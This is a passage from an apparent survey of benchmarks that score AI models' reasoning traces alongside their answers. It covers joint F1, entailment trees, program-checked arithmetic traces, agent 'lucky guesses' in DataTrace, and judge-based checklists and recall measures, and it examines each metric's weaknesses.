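| Supporting sentences | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Joint | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.55 |

Joint F1 combines the two products in the bottom row as 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55. Multiplying the answer and supporting-fact F1 scores would give 0.50. If the system returned all eight sentences from the two relevant paragraphs, joint F1 would be lower than the product of the F1 scores, at 0.48 compared with 0.51. Joint F1 is higher than the product when the answer has too many words and the evidence too few sentences, or the reverse, and lower when both have too much or both too little. The two are equal whenever the answer is exactly right.

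Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) warn in *XHotpotQA* that joint F1 is not the product of answer F1 and supporting-fact F1, but *Compiled Memory* (2026) defines it that way. Scores reported as joint F1 are therefore not always comparable.

The example also shows that an answer may not need every marked sentence. Sentence 7 says that Andrew Wood died days before the release of *Apple*, sentence 2 connects him to both bands, and sentence 1 names Malfunkshun. Those three are arguably enough. Sentence 4, which says that Mother Love Bone formed in Seattle in 1987, adds little, but omitting it still lowers recall.

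The first baseline lost a great deal when its evidence counted:

| Baseline on the test set (%) | Answer exact match | Joint exact match | Answer F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs supplied | 45.46 | 12.04 | 58.99 | 41.37 |
| Search across Wikipedia | 25.23 | 2.63 | 34.40 | 17.85 |

With ten paragraphs supplied, the system matched the evidence exactly on about 26% of the questions it answered correctly, only slightly better than its 22% on all questions. People also find exact matching hard. When Yang and colleagues compared the original crowd workers with others who answered the same questions, the original workers scored 91.40 on answer F1 and 82.55 on joint F1, but only 52.30 on joint exact match.

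The penalty for extra sentences can reverse a ranking. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) compares four systems on HotpotQA. The system with the highest answer exact match (49.67) had the lowest joint exact match (14.56), while the system with the lowest answer exact match (46.09) had the highest joint exact match (22.78). The first system also had the highest joint recall and the lowest joint precision, which suggests that it returned too many sentences rather than missing the right ones. The FEVER rule would have penalized it less.

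Systems trained on the marked sentences soon became better at finding them. In figures collected in *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019), a system called QFE raised exact match on the evidence from the baseline's 21.95 to 58.80 on the development set, but exact match on answers only from 44.44 to 53.70. Joint exact match rose from 11.56 to 35.40. Some of this skill may have depended little on the questions. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 60.0% of the supporting sentences in the training data are the first in their passage, so position alone is a useful clue.

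### From a list of sentences to a chain of inferences

A correct list of supporting facts shows that a system identified the evidence, but not that it combined it into an argument. A system could return all five sentences about Mother Love Bone and still choose "Malfunkshun" only because it was the only other band name in them. The list doesn't include intermediate conclusions, such as Andrew Wood being the member who died.

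In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) added the intermediate conclusions that connect supporting facts to an answer. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, covers 1,840 school science questions. For each question, trained annotators built a tree with known facts as its leaves. Each step combines two or more facts or earlier conclusions into a new sentence that they entail, and the final step produces a statement of the question and its answer. In one tree, two facts lead to the conclusion that eruptions block sunlight, and that conclusion combines with a third fact to support the answer. The average tree has 3.2 steps.

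A program aligns a model's tree with the annotators' tree and scores it on whether the model chose the right leaves, whether each step joins the right inputs, and whether the intermediate conclusions are close enough in meaning to the reference ones. The overall all-correct measure is 1 only if all of these are perfect. Because the model receives the correct answer at the start, the test measures explanation but not answer accuracy.

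When a fine-tuned model received exactly the facts it needed, its F1 for leaves was 99.0, but only 35.3% of its trees were perfect. Having the right facts did not ensure correct reasoning. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, a model chose the right facts but concluded that a person outside could see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. The share of perfect trees fell to 25.6% when 15 to 20 distracting sentences were added, and to 2.9% when the model had to search a whole corpus. In *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a model search for facts and build the tree one step at a time, and they report a gain of around 300% in overall correctness. If that is a gain over the 2.9%, most trees were still imperfect.

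The all-correct measure also rejects sound arguments. One tree may join three facts in a single step while another joins two of them first and then adds the third. Both trees have the same leaves and may be valid, but if the first is the reference, the second gets no credit for its steps. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest setting by hand and accepted 58%, compared with about 36% under the automatic measure.

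Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, break the chain into questions instead. They started from 300 Wikipedia passages and changed names and other key details, so that a model could not answer from memory. For each passage they wrote questions that take two, three or four steps, along with a sub-question for every step. They score each sub-answer as well as the final answer. A two-step question has eight possible patterns of right and wrong, and these are the ones that matter most here:

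| Share of two-step questions (%) | o1-preview | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-answers and the final answer right | 45.2 | 36.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Final answer right, at least one sub-answer wrong | 8.9 | 8.0 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| Both sub-answers right, final answer wrong | 9.8 | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

The first two rows give a retained share of 82% for GPT-4 and 43% for GPT-3.5, so more than half of GPT-3.5's correct answers came with a mistake in the chain. The third row shows the opposite failure, with GPT-4 getting the final answer wrong about a quarter of the time when it had both sub-answers right. These figures depend on exact wording. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "Messi" is marked wrong if the key has "Lionel Messi", so some of the apparent errors in each row may only be differences in wording. Also, a model that can answer a sub-question when asked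 may not have used that answer to reach its conclusion.

They also publish a combined score for the whole chain, which is a negative logarithm, so a higher score is worse. The F1 version of GPT-4's score rises from 0.7 on two-step questions to 2.3 on four-step ones.

### Evidence in several languages

HotpotQA's design is still in use. Barati and colleagues translated its questions and paragraphs into a mixture of 24 languages, choosing the language of each paragraph independently. In one example, the question is in Portuguese and the two paragraphs needed to answer it are in Swedish and Dutch.

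The paper's best system used one model to select sentences and another to answer from them. Both were small Llama models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The system's answer F1 was 51.62 and its joint F1 was 40.49. The paper does not attribute the whole gap to guesswork, because a system may also have found valid evidence that nobody marked, or may have recalled the answer.

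Given exactly the marked sentences, the answering model reached an F1 of 55.62, only four points higher than with the sentences the selector chose, so most of its errors were not caused by missing evidence. Three larger models, also given the marked sentences, had answer F1 scores 10 to 16 points lower when the question and the two paragraphs were in three different languages than when one paragraph was in the question's language. The selector's F1 differed by less than two points between these two groups. Language differences mainly affected how the models used the evidence, although the groups contained different questions, so other differences between them may have contributed.

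### Lucky guesses about broken databases

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. The researchers plant a fault in a working database and show the agent only a symptom. In one case, a dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table three steps upstream is supplying the previous day's exchange rates. The agent has to name the faulty object. Because the researchers planted the fault, a program can identify which objects lie on the path from cause to symptom, so nobody has to mark the evidence by hand.

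The benchmark scores the root cause as right or wrong. Evidence recall is the share of objects on the path that the agent inspected, according to the tools' records. The benchmark also measures the share of reference reasoning steps that the agent both performed and justified, but the main results table leaves this out. If the root cause is right but evidence recall is below one half, the answer counts as a lucky guess. For example, an agent that names the exchange-rate table passes if it inspected all three objects on the path, but not if it inspected only one.

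Each model made 128 attempts:

| Model | Correct root cause (%) | Correct with enough evidence (%) | Lucky guesses as a share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2 | 39.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4 | 34.4 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 |

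The evidence requirement lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged. Stronger models solve far more cases, but lucky guesses make up a similar share of their correct answers. The percentages for the weakest models are based on very few cases. Gemini's 16.0%, for example, is four answers out of 25. The threshold is also lenient, since an agent can miss one of three objects on the path and still pass. The share of lucky guesses would be higher if passing required every fact.

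All 75 lucky guesses were among the 326 correct answers on problems with an explicit error message or failed test, and none were among the 105 correct answers on problems where a figure was wrong but no error appeared. In a pilot, GPT-5 solved every case in which someone had renamed a column, but 92% of those answers counted as lucky guesses because the error message revealed the column. Replacing precise symptoms with generic ones reduced both accuracy and lucky guessing. "Lucky" is slightly unfair, since the message was a good clue, but the agents had not traced the fault to its source.

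Some flagged answers may rest on a sound investigation. The program accepts only one evidence path per problem, and on 7 of the 64 problems an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. An answer can also escape flagging without a sound investigation, because an agent can open every object on the path and ignore what it finds. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that evidence recall measures coverage, not whether the evidence led to the answer.

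The researchers also used the measure in training. Fine-tuning a model on reference evidence paths made it worse, with lucky guesses rising from 16.3% to 52.1% of its correct answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded evidence recall on correct answers cut that share to 5.4% and raised root-cause accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%. Because the reward depended on correctness as well as evidence, the improvement could have come from better investigation, from practice at finding the fault, or from both.

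## Synthetic problems whose reasoning a program can check

FEVER and HotpotQA relied on evidence that people had marked. A program that generates problems, as Eisner's does, already has every intermediate value, so a second program can compare a model's trace with those values without a judge. The trace must follow a form that the second program can parse, so most of these studies use artificial problems and train or prompt models to write in a fixed style.

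### Parsing written proofs

Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, an early dataset of this kind, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Each question gives some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true. For example, given that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous, the model must decide whether Fae is not herbivorous. Many questions use invented words such as "wumpus", so that a model can't rely on what it learned about cats in training. The generator writes its sentences with a simple grammar. To check a model's reasoning, a program runs that grammar in reverse to turn the model's sentences back into logical formulas, then checks whether each formula follows from earlier ones.

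Saparov and He's strictest measure accepts only proofs that move one small step at a time. Their most permissive measure also accepts proofs that skip a step or merge two rules into one, such as "cats are not herbivorous". In 48 experiments with models from the GPT-3 family, answer accuracy correlated poorly with the strict measure and best with the permissive one, and Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy was a suitable measure of reasoning. But this compares only averages, which can mislead, as they did for models X and Y. The questions are also true-or-false, so a guess is right half the time.

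On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of the steps from the best model, text-davinci-002, followed strictly from earlier ones. When its proofs failed, the first mistake was most often a valid step that led away from the goal, such as concluding that Fae is a mammal. A measure of step validity would not count such a step as an error.

### Answers and traces in generated arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compares answers and traces problem by problem. It uses iGSM, a generator that Ye and colleagues built to produce word problems like those in school mathematics. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The problem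 also gives the number of walruses in each estuary, which is irrelevant.

All iGSM arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The reference trace works out five quantities:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

These are the solution facts. A problem's depth is its number of operations. A given number, a copied value and a calculation with two numbers each count as one operation. This problem has a depth of five.

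The checking program parses the trace and verifies that each step uses only names defined earlier, takes exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, and gets the arithmetic right. It also checks that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace that passes these checks is valid. A valid trace covers every necessary quantity, because the last step needs its inputs, those inputs need theirs, and so on back to the given numbers. The share of problems with both a correct answer and a valid trace is therefore very close to a joint score.

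The match is not perfect. The program compares inputs by name, not by value, so a trace fails if it finds the organs per manatee by adding ilea to *manatees per marsh*, even though that number and the correct input are both 21. The program also ignores how a step combines its inputs, so it passes one trace that multiplies the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile, and gets the wrong answer.

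Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained only necessary quantities. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several depths, four of them beyond anything in the training data. These are the results for their main model:

| Number of operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
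|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and valid trace (% of problems) | 98.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Invalid traces (% of correct answers) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 31.6 |
| Retained share (%) | 99.5 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 |
| Answer accuracy (%) | 98.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 58.0 |

The first two rows determine the others. At 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers have invalid traces, so the retained share is 68.4%. Correct answers with valid traces make up 39.7% of all problems, so accuracy is 0.397 / 0.684, or 58.0%. Between 15 and 23 operations, accuracy falls by 41 percentage points and the joint figure by 59.

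The retained share fell because there were nearly three times as many invalid traces at 23 operations as at 20 (2,361 compared with 810). The share of invalid traces that came with a right answer was 32% at both depths, while the share for valid traces fell slightly, from 96% to 94%. A right answer was therefore weaker evidence of valid reasoning at 23 operations, although a valid trace still strongly indicated that the answer was right.

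Guessing would not produce so many right answers from invalid traces. A random guess is right about 4% of the time. Always answering 0 is right about 15% of the time, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

The extra chances for error in longer solutions account for little of the decline. If each operation failed independently at the rate implied by the 15-operation results, about 98% of traces would still be valid at 23 operations, but only 42% were. The model was nearly perfect at every depth in its training data, so the unfamiliar length of the problems probably matters more than length itself.

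The retained share was also more stable than accuracy. Two training runs with the same recipe reached 58.0% and 47.3% accuracy at 23 operations, but both had a retained share of 68%. A run with twice as much training reached 58.5% accuracy and a retained share of 71%. None of the runs matched the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported at this depth. They counted only answers with valid traces, so the comparable figure is 39.7%, and the shortfall is larger than the difference in accuracy.

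### How a wrong step leaves the answer right

The most common fault in these traces was a step that used the wrong input:

| Correct answers with invalid traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step uses the wrong input | 19 | 197 | 377 |
| The trace does not parse | 1 | 54 | 352 |
| Other faults | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 20 | 256 | 750 |

The program recorded no arithmetic errors among them. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces failed only the checks that compare a trace with the problem.

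In 234 of the 377 wrong-input cases at 23 operations, the substitution did not change the value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, one trace had to multiply a cheetah's number of mitral valves by the number of cells in each valve, but used the number of cells in a different organ. The cheetah in this problem has no mitral valves, so the product was 0 either way. In 20 cases the wrong value affected the final calculation but the answer still matched, and in 4 the trace never used the value again.

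A scorer that compared only values would probably accept the 234 harmless substitutions, which would raise the retained share from 68% to about 78%. Some parsing failures are minor too. One trace defines a lowercase *u* but later writes it as a capital *U*, and a teacher might not take a mark off for that. The 31.6% therefore includes some slips that a human marker would forgive, along with real breaks in the derivation.

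### Traces with unnecessary steps

Ye and colleagues noticed that models trained on iGSM leave out irrelevant quantities, and took this as evidence that the models plan what to calculate. But the training traces also left them out, and Puduppully and colleagues found that the models' behavior came largely from those traces. They trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, only 40.2% of this model's own traces contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When one in ten training traces included only the necessary quantities, the figure was 73.9%.

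The extra calculations did not make a trace invalid, and they may have helped on the deepest problems. The model trained on them was less accurate at 15 operations (86.5% compared with 98.8%) but more accurate at 23 (68.7% compared with 58.0%). A second run reached 67.0% at that depth. The advantage is uncertain because repeated runs of the original recipe differed by ten points. Still, a marker who penalised unnecessary steps could have preferred the model with fewer correct answers. Fact recall and the all-facts score avoid this problem because they count only the facts on the list.

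The original problems also made it hard to test for planning. The question always concerned the last quantity in the chain, so a model could look selective just by calculating to the end. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity without changing the rest of the problem, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary quantities rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were needed to answer the original question. More than 90% of the correct solutions still contained nothing unnecessary, so their conclusion that the model's selectivity fails this test seems too strong.

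### Students trained on right and wrong traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, applied program-checked traces to ordinary reading questions. They fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write traces that first give the type of question and then quote the facts needed to answer it.

One question asks where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the time relation as "during" and quotes the statement that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program builds this correct trace from the dataset's labels, and a model's trace counts as correct only if both the time relation and the quoted statement are right.

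In one condition, the students learned from correct traces and correct answers. In the other, the researchers kept the correct answers but deliberately gave each trace a wrong question type and wrong facts. They used three datasets: CoTemp, with questions about overlapping periods of time, MARCO, with real search queries, and bAbI, with simple reasoning exercises. The following figures are all for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after training on *correct* traces:

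| | CoTemp | MARCO | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (% of questions) | 39.55 | 33.7 | 94.41 |
| Correct answer, incorrect trace (% of questions) | 25.7 | 32.7 | 71.54 |
| Implied retained share (%) | 35 | 3 | 24 |

The last row is the first row minus the second, divided by the first, which assumes that both cover the same questions. The paper also gives rates of 2.5% on MARCO and 22.61% on bAbI for correct answers with correct traces, but those figures match Qwen's totals, not Llama's.

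An incorrect trace may still contain the right evidence. On CoTemp, Llama quoted the right facts for 79.4% of questions but named the right question type for only 39.09%. Qwen made the same kind of mistake on the Haigazian University question, where it quoted the right fact but called the relation "equal". A score based only on solution facts would rate such traces much higher. On bAbI, by contrast, the type was right more often than the facts, for 61.7% of questions compared with 24.73%.

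On bAbI, the correctness of a trace barely predicted the correctness of the answer. About 5.5% of Llama's correct traces came with a wrong answer, nearly the same as its error rate on all questions. A version of Llama trained without traces got 96.5% of answers right, so the task hardly required them. On iGSM problems with 23 operations, by contrast, a model trained without traces scored 17.7%, little better than always answering 0. Right answers seem least tied to right traces on problems that a model can answer without written working.

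Training on deliberately incorrect traces had mixed effects. On CoTemp, it raised Llama's accuracy to 45.58%, slightly above the 44.65% the model reached without traces. On MARCO, Llama scored 28.9% after incorrect traces and 33.7% after correct ones, and on bAbI it scored 86.17% and 94.41%. A larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 79.30% on CoTemp with incorrect traces, slightly below its 82.02% with correct ones.

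On MARCO, the Llama model trained to quote wrong facts quoted the right ones for 43.9% of questions, about twice the rate of the model trained on right facts (21.4%). This is hard to explain, and it makes the 3% retained share on that dataset less trustworthy. For the students trained on incorrect traces, a statistical test found no significant association between correct traces and correct answers. Failing to detect an association doesn't prove that the two are independent, though Bhambri and colleagues treat the result as confirmation that they are.

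### What programs check in frontier models

Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to frontier models, the most capable of the day. Studies that use programs to check frontier models usually don't check the written reasoning. Eisner's program checks a submitted table of values, and Kwok and colleagues' program reads records of which database objects an agent opened.

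*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on logic puzzles such as sudoku. A program can check the board after every move and report, for instance, that two shaded cells are touching. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting solved 20.2% of a set of 84 puzzles in a single attempt and 56.0% when it could use this feedback to correct itself. The program checks only whether a position breaks a rule, so a lucky guess can pass as easily as a sound deduction. Nothing checks the reasoning behind the moves, so the benchmark has no joint score.

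Free text is harder to check because it must first be translated into logic. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) proposes checking it step by step with an automated theorem prover. In its opening example, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both reach the right conclusion, but GPT-3.5-Turbo introduces unsupported information in two steps and contradicts the premises in a third. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes such checking of general prose as under-explored, since each step needs its own translation. Even if the prover is exact, a translation error can make a sound step fail or a faulty one pass. Many benchmarks for larger models therefore use a language model as the judge.

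It looks feasible to test larger models' written reasoning exactly on some artificial problems. Puduppully and colleagues point out that GSM-Infinite, a generated arithmetic benchmark for pretrained models, already has the dependency information a checker needs, although it scores only final answers. The models would also have to write traces that a program can parse. Saparov and He got GPT-3 models to do this by putting eight worked examples in the prompt.

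## Benchmarks where a language model checks reasoning against a reference

For questions about subjects such as financial reports and medical cases, researchers write a reference that lists what the reasoning must establish, and a language-model judge checks the solver's free text for each item. The score depends on what the reference lists, how many valid ways of reaching the answer it allows, and how much of the solver's reasoning the judge is given.

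### An answer and a checklist in one verdict

An early example was DetectiveQA, a 2024 benchmark that scored the evidence in a model's account of a detective novel. Zhuang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) object in *DocPuzzle* that such tests use only one kind of document. Their benchmark has 100 questions in Chinese about literature, news, policy documents, financial reports and scientific papers, with texts typically about 10,000 tokens long. Each question has a standard answer and a checklist. A response passes only if its answer is right and it meets every requirement on the checklist, so the result is very close to a joint score.

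One question asks what share of City X's market for semiconductor materials consisted of polishing materials in 2019. The reference solution takes nine steps. It finds that polishing materials were worth $2.443 billion, all of it from City X, and that the whole semiconductor market was worth $56.5 billion. City X had 22% of that market, or $12.43 billion, so the answer is 19.65%. The checklist accepts any answer between 18% and 21%, but the response must also include the figures of about 2.4 and 56.5 billion. Because the checklist includes only these two intermediate results, a solver can merge or reorder the other steps and still pass.

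Checking the two required figures can also fail a solver who reads the question differently. In the English translation, wafer materials' share of the market "increased by 5%" in 2020, and the reference solution uses a rise from 58% to 63%. A solver who assumes a proportional rise gets 60% for 2019, $54.6 billion for the whole market and a final answer of 20.3%. That answer is in the accepted range, so the result depends on whether the judge accepts 54.6 as "about 56.5".

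The judge is GPT-4o. It receives the question, the standard answer, the checklist and the response, with instructions to compare the answers, check the response against the checklist, and mark the response correct only if it passes both tests. Zhuang and colleagues use three differently worded versions of these instructions and take the majority verdict. They run the whole evaluation three times and average the results:

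| Score on DocPuzzle (%) | Ordinary prompt | With "Let's think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 69.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.3 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 41.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 39.7 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.3 | 17.3 |

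The distilled DeepSeek model's score is 41.3% in the paper's abstract instead of 39.7%. All these models are now old, and Zhuang and colleagues deliberately made the question set hard by removing any question that all their trial models solved.

They publish no separate figure for answer accuracy, so readers can't calculate the retained share or tell how many correct answers the checklist rejected. This matters for the right-hand column, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more than nine points when the prompt asked it to think step by step. It may have reasoned better, or it may have reached the same answers and written down more of the intermediate figures that the checklist requires. Scores for the answers alone would help distinguish these explanations.

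The single verdict is also weak because the judge sees the standard answer beside the checklist and might approve a solution just because its answer matches. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* recommends giving a judge corrupted reasoning with the correct answer left in place, to see whether its approval rate changes.

### Recall of doctors' reasons

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores answers and reasons separately. The researchers used language models to turn published medical case reports into 14,489 diagnostic problems, 897 of them for testing. Each problem comes with a list of the reasons the report's authors gave for their diagnosis. A judge model, o4-mini, decides whether each reason appears in the solver's trace. Reasoning recall is the average share of reasons it finds, calculated the same way as fact recall.

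In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other causes: a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or another illness. The reasoning from a small Llama model covered only the first of these, so its recall was one out of three, and the model gave the wrong diagnosis. After training on other cases from the dataset, the model gave the right diagnosis with a recall of three out of three.

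Even the better trace rules out rejection of the new liver because tacrolimus levels were low, although low levels of this anti-rejection drug make rejection more likely. This mistake doesn't lower recall, which counts only the listed reasons. Wu and colleagues chose not to penalise additional reasons because a case report may not mention everything a doctor considered.

These are the results before any training on the dataset:

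| | One attempt right (%) | At least one of ten attempts right (%) | Reasoning recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.0 | 64.5 | not available |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 64.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 27.2 | 39.8 | 59.0 |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8 | 38.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.1 | 33.2 | 45.1 |
| m1-7b-23k | 15.5 | 29.1 | 49.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.4 | 28.7 | 32.4 |

The researchers measured recall on one trace per case, picked at random from the correct attempts if there were any. The middle column therefore gives the share of scored traces that reached the right diagnosis. Although the two averages cover the same traces, they only set limits on a combined score. For DeepSeek-R1, the softer joint score could be from 0.12 to 0.48.

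MedReason-8B was more accurate than m1-7b-23k but recalled fewer of the doctors' reasons. Across the models, recall correlated with accuracy (0.71), but slightly more strongly with trace length (0.79). A longer trace has more chances to mention a listed reason, and recall does not penalize extra material.

Training on the dataset raised Llama's success within ten attempts from 33.2% to 47.9%, but its recall only from 45.1% to 48.5%. Qwen's recall rose much more, from 32.4% to 48.6%. The training traces were themselves made from doctors' lists of reasons, so a model could raise its recall partly by learning to name the diagnoses it rejects. Wu and colleagues advise reading recall as agreement with the reasoning of many clinicians, since there is no single correct account of a diagnosis.

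*MedGuideX* (2026) reuses the measure and reports a recall of 62.77% for its own model, trained on clinical guidelines, compared with 50.78% for GPT-5.0. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full reasoning, so its recall reflects only its written explanation. Some of the twelve-point gap may come from the brevity of that explanation.

### Minimal skeletons and early errors

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote a "minimal reasoning skeleton" for each of 150 mathematics problems. A skeleton lists the assertions that a correct solution needs. The lists have 2 to 10 items, 4.65 on average.

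A judge, Gemini-3-Pro, compares the solver's steps with the skeleton and marks each step valid or invalid, allowing for differences in wording. A formula called HCRS, short for Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score, turns those marks into a score from 0 to 10:

HCRS = max(0, base score − length penalty − early-error penalty).

A solution with *N* steps gets a base score of 10 times the fraction of its steps that are valid. The length penalty is 4*r*eʳ, where *r* is the difference between *N* and the reference number of steps, divided by the reference number. The penalty is multiplied by 1.5 if the solution is too short, and its maximum is 3.

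The early-error penalty is

5 × (1 − *H*(*t* − 1) / *H*max),

where *t* is the position of the first invalid step. *H* is a running total of the estimated risk of a first error at each step, based on traces from 14 models, and *H*max is its final value. An error in the first step costs the full 5 points because no risk has yet accumulated. Later errors cost less, and errors after step 25 cost nothing.

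Suppose a skeleton has five assertions and four solvers all reach the right answer:

| Trace | Base score | Length penalty | Early-error penalty | HCRS | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five valid steps, one for each assertion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Eight valid steps that cover all five assertions | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |
| One valid step that covers one assertion | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.2 |
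| Five steps, of which only the first is invalid | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.8 |

If the invalid step in the last row came fifth instead, and 40% of the total risk had accumulated by then, the penalty would be 3 and the score would be 5.

The second and third rows show that HCRS can differ greatly from fact recall. A complete solution with three extra steps gets the same score as a single line that leaves out four of the five assertions. The base score counts only the valid steps the solver wrote, so a missing assertion affects HCRS only through the length penalty, which is capped at 3. Zheng and colleagues intend the skeleton to let solvers write as much as they like, but the length penalty works against this.

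The formula also affects their count of lucky guesses. The 14 models produced 2,100 traces, of which 996 had correct answers. Zheng and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if its HCRS is 3 or less, and 66 of the 996 (6.6%) meet that criterion. The last solver in the table would also meet it, despite getting four of five steps right, but a solver who guessed the answer and added one true statement would not. The 66 traces are worth reading, but 6.6% is a poor estimate of how often models guess.

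Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest HCRS, at 4.89, followed by Doubao-Seed-1.6 at 4.78 and Qwen3-Max at 4.69. Penalties lowered the models' scores by about 2.7 to 3.2 points. Zheng and colleagues also report a holistic score, which is 70% HCRS and 30% answer accuracy on the same ten-point scale. The highest holistic score was 5.14. If that was Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, its answer accuracy works out to about 57%.

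They conclude that accuracy can overestimate how robust a model's reasoning is, citing a best accuracy of 5.8 out of 10 and an average holistic score of 4.36. This comparison is weak evidence because the first number is the best of 14 models and the second is an average. The holistic scale also takes off about three points for length and early errors, which would lower the scores even if the models reasoned fairly well.

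A reference can also be wrong. In one of the paper's sample problems, the solver must make 6 from the numbers 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30. Each addition or subtraction earns one point, each multiplication or division earns two, and reaching 6 earns six more. The reference gives (78 ÷ 2 ÷ 13) + (91 − 1) ÷ 30 as the maximum, worth 14 points. But 30 × 13 × 1 ÷ (78 × 2 − 91) also makes 6, uses each number once, and is worth 15, so a judge that relied on the reference would mark the better solution wrong.

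The skeleton for this problem also includes advice, such as prioritizing the operations that earn more points. A trace can follow this advice but can't entail it, because advice is neither true nor false. Skeletons like this measure whether a solver used the expected strategy.

### Allowing for other routes

The simplest way to allow for valid solutions that the reference leaves out is to tell the judge to be flexible. *SATBench* (2025) does this for puzzles made from logical formulas, where a model has to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. One arrangement that satisfies the conditions is enough to show that they can, but showing that they cannot takes an argument, and a bare "no" could be a guess. For the impossible puzzles, the judge therefore receives the solver's trace and a reference explanation of why the conditions conflict. It passes the trace if the reasoning is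 valid and reflects that conflict, even if the solver never states it explicitly.

A language model judge handles differences in wording, but a puzzle can have more than one conflict. Suppose the conditions state both that Ana has the fish and that she doesn't, and also that Ben has the cat and that he doesn't. Either conflict proves the puzzle impossible. If the reference mentions only Ana, a trace that identifies the conflict about Ben is a complete proof but doesn't match the reference. The judge's instructions require the "actual cause", so the judge could reject this proof even though it is sound.

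In *LingBench++* (2025), a benchmark of linguistic problems, a judge rates the reasoning on five dimensions. Three compare it with a reference and two consider it on its own, so an unusual solution can still do well on those two. However, the ratings don't show which required facts are missing, so they can't replace a list of those facts.

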